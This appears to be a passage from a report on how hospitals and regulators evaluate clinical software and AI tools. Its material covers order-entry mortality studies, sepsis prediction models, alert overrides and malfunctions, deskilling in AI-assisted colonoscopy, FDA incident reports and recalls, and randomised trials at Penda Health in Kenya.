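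Several procedures had changed along with the software. Doctors used to order drugs while a child was still on the way, but the new system did not accept orders until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, said in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006) that ordering for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, and that a doctor could not add orders while a pharmacist had the record open. Nurses could no longer take urgent drugs from a cabinet near the bed without a computer order.

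Other hospitals installed software from the same vendor, Cerner, without a rise in deaths. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes how leaders from Seattle's children's hospital met their Pittsburgh counterparts before Seattle's launch. The Seattle hospital prepared standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Stanford's children's hospital launched its system in 2007 after studying the experience of both hospitals and others.

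| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | Children transferred from other hospitals | Children in intensive care | Children across the hospital |
| Time covered after launch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Death rate | Rose from 2.8% to 6.6% | 4.2% before, 3.5% after; could be chance | Fell by 20% after adjustment |
| Preparation | Whole hospital switched in six days, without order sets | Order sets and an emergency route for drugs | Extensive customisation |

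Christopher Longhurst, Stanford's chief medical information officer, told Healthcare Innovation (*CPOE and Patient Safety*, 2013) that urgent drugs, scans and laboratory results arrived faster after the launch, which he suggested was one reason deaths fell. Harm from medication, which ordering software is mainly supposed to prevent, did not change significantly.

### What the three hospitals show

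Critics had good reasons to doubt that the software caused the Pittsburgh deaths. The five months after launch ran from October to March, when more children have serious infections, while the 13 months before covered every season. But according to MDedge, a comparison of matched five-month periods still found more deaths with the new system. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, a study of an emergency department that found no change in deaths, also objects that five months was too short for doctors to adapt. Longhurst said that the whole increase came from the first three months. If so, doctors' need for time to adapt is a reason not to expect the higher death rate to last, but it doesn't make the early deaths less serious.

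A more damaging objection is that the hospital made several changes at once. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, count five, only one of which was computerised ordering. The others included moving drug dispensing to a central pharmacy and separating nurses from doctors while orders were being written. Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effects of changes that all started in the same week. Han and colleagues also described delays in treatment without measuring them, so they could not check whether the children who died had waited longer than those who survived.

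Stanford's study has the same basic design, and its result deserves the same suspicion. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.8% fall in mortality to a 40% fall, so it only just excludes no change. Longhurst also said that his team decided to publish after seeing 18 months of falling mortality. Hospitals that see no change have less reason to write a paper, so chance falls are more likely to be published than chance rises or no change.

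Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, judge the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" because the designs and the installations differed. Still, the contrast supports the limited conclusion that buying this vendor's software does not automatically lead to a rise in mortality like Pittsburgh's, and that a hospital can't assume the product will perform on its own wards as it did elsewhere. The differences in procedure are a plausible explanation, because children in intensive care can die from a delay of minutes and Pittsburgh's procedures added delays. But we can't tell from the three studies which procedure mattered most. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, warn that problems like Pittsburgh's are common elsewhere.

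Large increases in deaths seem to be rare. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* reviewed 54 studies of hospitals or clinics that introduced electronic records. Mortality was significantly lower afterward in 23 studies, not significantly different in 29 and significantly higher in two. These counts do not show how large the effects were, and a study may have found no significant change because it was small.

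Early harm is hard to detect, as a study of a Saudi intensive care unit shows. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* compared deaths over four periods around the launch. Over the longest, with 2,536 patients, the adjusted odds of dying in intensive care were almost unchanged (odds ratio 0.98, interval 0.7 to 1.3). For the first month, with 75 patients after the launch and 69 before, the interval ran from 0.4 to 3.2, so the odds could have more than halved or more than tripled. Early trouble like Pittsburgh's could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Hospitals can spot it sooner by also tracking something more frequent than death, such as the minutes from an urgent order to the first dose. Stanford tracked 32 measures, including these times and mortality.

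### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers can also use records to check whether a model's alerts are correct. In 2021 Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an evaluation of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. Any counts in the table that they did not publish are calculated from the published counts by subtraction.

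| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Besides missing two thirds of the patients with sepsis, the model had a positive predictive value of only 12%, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Only 183 of the 843 correct alerts were for patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. These patients, whom an alert could help most, made up 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

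Epic replied that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and ignored the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the model on. Hospitals do adjust the threshold, and a lower one would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms. Moving the threshold cannot change the AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds. Epic's reply is a stronger argument against applying Michigan's figures to every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

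### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A sepsis model can look accurate because it detects that a doctor is already treating the patient. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:15 the model processes the order and raises the score. At 14:00 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the score with the 14:00 diagnosis will count the higher score as a warning almost four hours early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

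In 2024 Kamran and colleagues used about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan to measure how much the AUC of sepsis models depends on which scores are counted. When they included every score from a patient's stay, the first model's AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to guessing, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A buyer who sees a high AUC for a deterioration alert should therefore ask whether the evaluators stopped counting scores once staff began to respond.

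### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

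| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The second version also performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). So the problem that Kamran and colleagues found explains little of the second version's accuracy.

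The thresholds in the table strongly support local testing. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 37 at Emory but 14 at Michigan, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of cases there. The model did better at sites where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse at specialised centres, where patients had more complicated illnesses and more cases began later in the stay.

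Excluding some cases also makes the sensitivity look higher than it would be on a ward. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. If these patients are counted as missed, the share of all sepsis patients flagged in time falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and to between 48% and 54% elsewhere. No warning system could do much for a patient who arrives with obvious sepsis, but a hospital planning its staffing should know that the alert won't cover these cases.

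Nurses would still see mostly false alarms. The model computes a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers estimated that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total considerably, but the remaining alerts were no more likely to be correct. The table shows better results because it counts each patient once and treats any high score before sepsis began as a correct warning. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct warnings came more than 81 hours before sepsis began, so some may have been unrelated to the infection that followed.

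The alerts may also have led to some of the diagnoses that were used to confirm them. To count as having sepsis, a patient needed failing organs and a suspected infection, and the researchers inferred suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the alert will be counted as correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats isn't counted as having it, so failing to flag her doesn't lower the model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new model launched and that staff had already been getting alerts from the old one, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

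### Faster responses and fewer deaths

The best-known evidence linking a sepsis alert to survival comes from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University. In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on five hospitals where TREWS had flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. They compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for severity and other differences, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded a company that sells the system.

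Quick treatment of sepsis probably does save lives, but the comparison may exaggerate how many. Clinicians respond faster when the illness is easy to recognise, and patients with unclear symptoms may be more likely to die for other reasons. In this invented example, speed makes no difference to survival:

| | Response within three hours | Later or no response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear symptoms (10% die) | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
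| Unclear symptoms (20% die) | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All patients | 80 of 600 die (13.3%) | 70 of 400 die (17.5%) |

Patients who got a prompt response died less often, by 4.2 percentage points, but this may be only because more of them had clear symptoms. Adams and colleagues could adjust for blood pressure and laboratory results, but records seldom show how puzzling a patient seemed or how busy the shift was. The bias could also run the other way. If nurses hurry to the patients who look sickest, the fast group will include more people who were going to die anyway, and the study will understate the benefit.

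Both groups in this comparison had the alert, so the result concerns the value of responding quickly to TREWS. It doesn't show how patients would do without the system, which a hospital deciding whether to buy it would want to know. Doctors on a well-run ward might have treated the same patients just as quickly without the alert.

### What an override means

In 2006 van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them, meaning they dismissed the alert and carried on. An override can be the right decision, for example when a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy has taken penicillin safely for years. High override rates are often cited as evidence of alert fatigue, but they don't establish it on their own.

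Reviewers have to read patients' records to judge whether overriding an alert was appropriate. Nanji and colleagues did this in 2014 for a sample of overrides from outpatient clinics, where doctors had overridden 53% of 157,483 alerts. The reviewers judged about half of the sampled overrides appropriate, but the share differed greatly between the two types of alert below. The last column is the first column multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate.

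| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% | about 6% |
| Drug or dose is unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | about 69% |

The allergy alert mostly wastes doctors' time and needs better data or stricter rules about when it appears. The kidney alert is usually right, so the hospital needs to find out why doctors ignore it. A manager could not see this difference from override rates alone. For an AI alert, a hospital could have reviewers judge a random sample of dismissed alerts every month, along with a sample of accepted ones, since doctors may also accept bad advice.

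Evidence that large numbers of alerts cause overrides is less direct. In 2017 Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. This fits alert fatigue, but patients who trigger many reminders tend to have complicated illnesses, so their doctors may have more good reasons to refuse. The researchers found no decline over time in responses to a newly introduced alert. Fatigue may therefore depend more on how many useless alerts clinicians see than on how long they have had the system.

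### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Staff rarely notice when an alert stops appearing, though they can complain about one that appears too often. In 2016 Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved a rule that reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a long time, because the drug can damage the thyroid. In 2009 somebody changed the drug's internal code in another system, but the rule still used the old code. Nobody noticed until 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration.

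The failure was gradual, which made it hard to see. Patients whose records still contained the old code continued to trigger reminders, while new patients did not. If an alert fires 3% less often each month, no single month looks strange, but after three years it fires only a third as often. Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier would reveal a drop of about 31%. In another of the four cases, an accidental edit disabled a reminder to test young children for lead. The other two malfunctions produced needless alerts, including advice to give aspirin or a similar drug to patients who were already taking one.

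Similar problems occurred outside Boston. Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers at other institutions, and 27 of the 29 who replied had experienced at least one malfunction. Two thirds had malfunctions at least once a year. People who had seen such failures may have been more willing to reply, but the survey could also have missed malfunctions that nobody had found.

A similar fault in an AI system may be even harder to find. A rule that loses its input stops producing alerts, but a model can keep producing plausible scores from incomplete data. If a renamed field stops blood pressure from reaching the ward alert, the software might fill in a normal value and give every patient a slightly lower score. Hospitals should therefore monitor the inputs and the spread of scores as well as the number of alerts. Xu and colleagues found little attention to post-deployment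 monitoring in the research they reviewed.

### Does long use erode skill?

Records can also show how well people perform without an AI after they have got used to working with one. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor looks. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

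In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association between the introduction of AI and lower detection remained after adjustment for other factors.

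The study compared the three months before and after launch, so other things could explain the decline, such as a change in the patients, the season or an existing trend. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed to workload. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The study was also too short to show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

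A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
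|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group was significantly worse after losing it than before having it. The less experienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. The three with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the later average came mostly from doctors who had found more polyps all along. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

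The two studies also differed in whether doctors were still using AI. The Polish doctors were using it for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, a habit that could carry over into unaided examinations on the same day. If they are right, the Norwegian result offers little reassurance to a hospital whose software suddenly fails, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, will have used AI recently. In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the data covered three years, and any improvement with practice over that time could have hidden a loss.

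Doctors who learn with AI from the start may respond differently, since they have no earlier habits to lose. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of doctors trained with and without such software and found that those trained with it did better work. The study had only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

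## Incident reports and recalls

Record studies cover only the systems researchers chose to study. Incident reports can come from any hospital or home where somebody noticed a problem, so they can reveal failures that no tester foresaw, but they are poor evidence of how often those failures happen.

### Who has to report

The FDA receives more than two million reports a year of suspected device-related deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who must file them:

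| Who | What they must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | The same kinds of malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |
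| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions. Suppose the ward alert sends a warning to a pager that nobody carries. If the patient dies and staff suspect the software, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer, but it doesn't have to tell either of them if a nurse happens to walk past in time to help. If the software falls outside the legal definition of a device, these reporting duties don't apply even when a patient dies.

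Clinicians and patients can also report voluntarily. Most reports become public in the MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. In March 2026 the FDA announced that in May it would replace MAUDE with a single system for all the products it regulates. But The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still used MAUDE in August.

### Device fault or use problem?

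Each report carries standard codes for the type of problem. openFDA, the agency's public data service, gives these counts for some of the codes in reports received from April to August 2026:

| Problem code | Times used |
|---|---|
| Incorrect, inadequate or imprecise result or reading | 156,996 |
| Insufficient information about the problem | 17,981 |
| Computer software problem | 11,850 |
| Use of incorrect settings | 9,078 |
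| Improper procedure or method | 7,457 |
| Use of device problem | 6,989 |

The most common of these codes describes what happened but not why. A blood glucose meter can give a wrong reading because its sensor is faulty or because its owner used an expired test strip. Analysts therefore read the written account, if there is one, and judge whether the device failed, the user made an error, or the design led the user to make the error.

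That judgement can be hard with infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body at a set rate. FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* describes a fault called "key bounce", where the pump registers one key press as several. If a nurse enters 10 mL an hour, the pump may register 100. An investigator who finds the pump set to 100 could easily conclude that the nurse mistyped.

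### How reports changed the rules for infusion pumps

By 2010, the FDA had received more than 56,000 reports about infusion pumps over five years, including reports of more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls between 2005 and 2009. The most common problems included failures of built-in alarms and ambiguous on-screen instructions that led to dosing errors.

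The reports do not show how many of those deaths the pumps caused. But the FDA found problems with software and human factors in pumps from many makers. If nurses at different hospitals keep misreading the same kind of screen, retraining them is unlikely to be enough.

In April 2010, FDA began an initiative that included additional requirements for infusion pump makers. The agency concluded from the reports and recalls that better checking of designs could prevent many injuries, according to guidance quoted in FDA's *Assurance Case Report (guidance section 6)*. The guidance recommended that makers submit an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that the pump is safe for its intended use. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* says the agency successfully carried out its planned actions, which is a weaker claim than saying that injuries fell.

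### Machine-learning devices in the FDA's reports

In 2023 David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia published an analysis of 266 reports filed between 2015 and October 2021 about 25 machine-learning devices. Two researchers separately classified the main cause of each event, and a third helped settle disagreements.

In 218 of the 266 reports (82%), the problem was in the data entering the device. In 203 of those 218, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical or electrical faults, unlike in the ward example, where the blood pressure readings were stale. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. Data problems make up about four in ten of the other 82 reports. In 25 of the 266, the main cause was an algorithm that gave a wrong or inaccurate result.

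Use problems were rare but more often harmful:

| Main cause | Reports | Reports of patient harm |
|---|---|---|
| Use problem | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| Device problem | 248 | 33 (13%) |

Harm was 4.2 times as likely in reports of use problems as in reports of device problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The reporting rules probably exaggerate the difference. A maker must report a harmless malfunction if it could seriously hurt someone next time. But when a nurse misreads a score and corrects herself, nothing has malfunctioned, so probably nobody files a report. With 57 more reports of harmless use problems, the harm rate for use problems would have been 10 in 75, the same 13% as for device problems.

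The individual accounts are more useful than the ratio. Five people got a "normal" heart rhythm result from a home monitor while having heart attacks, and one of them delayed seeking care because of it. The monitor can detect certain rhythm disorders but not heart attacks. The maker pointed to the labelling and blamed use error. But people with chest pain will predictably consult a heart monitor, so the maker could print a warning beside every normal result.

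In another case, a person planning radiotherapy from home on a small laptop accidentally clicked a function that moved the target. The reviewer who approved the plan didn't notice, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. A test in a well-equipped mock clinic would probably not have included planning on a small laptop.

### What later analyses found

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a home blood glucose meter and a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms, accounted for 63% of them. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date, compared with 22% of reports for medical devices in general.

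The categories were unreliable too. Both reports labelled as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but neither linked the death to the meter. In a third case, a heart scan analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent care. The maker traced the error to an analyst, so Babic and colleagues think "injury" was the wrong label. Their view is debatable, because the FDA's rules count user error among the possible causes of a reportable event, and the analyst's mistake affected the patient just as a software error would have.

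A small number of incident reports doesn't show that a product is safe. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that relays patients' vital signs and alarms to staff elsewhere, but in both cases an emergency alert had failed to reach the intended people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports on 36 devices, about 5% of the devices it examined. The devices without reports may have worked well, or hospitals may have rarely used them, or nobody may have reported their failures.

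### Recalls soon after clearance

A recall is a maker's removal or correction of a product already on the market, so recalled software may stay in use after an update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI medical devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recall events.

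Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. These early recalls affected just over 3% of the devices, some of which had several.

Nearly all these devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires a maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require prospective testing in people. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and specialty. Testing on new patients could plausibly have caught some of the faults, but the association has other possible explanations.

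Hardware could partly explain the link between a lack of published clinical studies and recalls. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner has many more parts that can fail. If scanners also come with published clinical studies less often, hardware would account for some of the link. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware.

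Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices, including 43 that their makers had recalled. The raw recall rates were 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for hardware and other differences, their model estimated that a typical device's first-year recall risk was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. The model deliberately shrinks weak associations, and 43 recalled devices are too few to rule out a larger effect.

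Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that these companies may rush products out. Another possible explanation is that they sell more units and have more staff looking for faults. The researchers also relied on public summaries, which may have left out validation studies for some devices counted as unvalidated.

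Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, but their data give little reason to prefer it to tests on stored cases. Devices averaged 2.0 recalls with prospective validation and 1.9 with retrospective validation.

Usage problems are also associated with recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%) and 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment, the hazard of recall was 3.3 times as high for devices with a reported problem, but the 95% credible interval of 0.97 to 10.7 just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Some of the reports may also have come after the recall, or because of it.

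### A navigation system for sinus surgery

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. According to a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the change and has received at least 100 since.

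The reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 patients. In most cases, the system allegedly gave the surgeon wrong information about an instrument's position. Two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were still in progress in February 2026, and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Integra says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting material from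 the public.

The reports rose from about three a year to about 25. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, that alone would account for the increase, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. The AI feature is also only one part of the system. According to Acclarent, it identifies anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. A wrong instrument position could come from that software, the tracking equipment, or a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. To tell these apart, investigators would need the system's logs, the software version and a record of what the surgeon saw.

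The AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reported harms, lists one of the two stroke cases, but the entry's only source is the Reuters investigation, so it adds no independent evidence.

Similar disputes arise over milder incidents. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing them, Medtronic said the device had missed only one event and no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to "user confusion" and some to problems with displaying data. These could be the same problem if the display confused the users.

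### What the reports leave out

Few reports state whether AI was involved. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who filed them may not have known that the device contained any. Researchers have to search by product name, which is laborious in MAUDE. A search returns at most 500 records, and users can search only some of the fields (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026, *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction*).

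The database also doesn't record how often people use each device. Suppose hospitals use alert A two million times and send 200 reports, and use alert B 50,000 times and send 20. A has ten times as many reports but a quarter of B's reported failure rate. If staff report one in ten of A's failures and half of B's, the true rates are 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 1,250 for B, so A fails slightly more often.

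Wrong advice is probably severely under-reported. A doctor who follows a bad recommendation may see the result as her own mistake, or never learn that the advice was wrong. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a product useless may ignore it, so nobody has a reason to file a report.

### What a useful report would contain

A thin report on the invented ward alert might read: "Patient deteriorated. Low score. Software worked as designed." A useful one would look more like this:

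*Version 4.2, alert threshold 0.6. At 02:10 the score was 0.31, based on a blood pressure taken at 23:50. The nurse, who had 14 patients, saw the score at 02:15. She thought it was current and put off her check until 04:00. The screen showed the age of the reading only after a click. The patient went to intensive care at 04:20 and recovered.*

This account lets an analyst see that the input was old, the screen hid its age and the nurse was busy, without having to choose between "device" and "user" as the cause. The version number matters because software changes. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates. The maker should add how many patients the alert covered that month and whether other hospitals had the same delay in their data. The hospital should save the logs and the displayed score before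 an update or a new reading replaces them.

Even excellent reports on single patients would miss some faults. Babic and colleagues describe a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. No single result is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The error appears only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the number of patients who had the disease. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that makers also send the FDA quarterly updates on the device's performance and on changes to its training data or to where it is used.

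## Randomised trials in routine care

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better with an AI system or without it. Incident reports can't show this, and neither can record studies if other things changed at the same time, as they did in Pittsburgh. In a trial, chance determines which patients get care with the AI, so other differences between the groups arise only by chance and tend to shrink as the trial grows. One large randomised programme tested a language model in Kenyan clinics, and another tested an image-reading system in Swedish breast screening.

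### Whom to randomise

Drug trials usually randomise patients, because giving one patient a pill doesn't change what the next patient gets. But clinicians learn from software, so using it with one patient can change how they treat the next. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied an AI tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. The share of visits in which the tool's first check found a serious problem fell from 45% to 35% in eleven weeks among clinicians who could see its alerts, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those who couldn't.

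If the tool had been switched on or off at random for each patient, clinicians would have carried what they learned from it into the visits without it, and the comparison would have understated the tool's effect. Researchers call this contamination, and they can avoid most of it by randomising clinicians, so that each one always or never has the AI. Clinicians may still pass on tips, and one at Penda reported that better note-taking had spread to colleagues without the tool. Randomising whole clinics would largely prevent that too.

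The price is statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians. The design effect is the factor by which a trial has to grow to make up for this:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician (or per clinic), and ρ measures how similar those patients' results are, from 0 (no more similar than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). For Penda's later trial, the researchers assumed about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of only 0.0056. The planned 9,000 patients were therefore equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. If the researchers had randomised the 16 clinics instead, with about 580 patients each and the same ρ, the design effect would have been 4.3 and the patients would have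 been equivalent to about 2,200 independent ones.

### Redesigning a tool that clinicians ignored

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. The first version of the tool, AI Consult, commented on a patient's notes only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. A team led by Ambrose Agweyu later reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The advice was actively harmful in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 records, the advice fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's first notes.

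Penda had audited 100 cases itself and found no harmful advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs the checks automatically. The designers first tried checking the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The final design checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on to the next. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it.

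Pre-launch testing exposed a fault in which acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Penda staff discovered a second problem, which the testing had missed, by shadowing clinicians at work: the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

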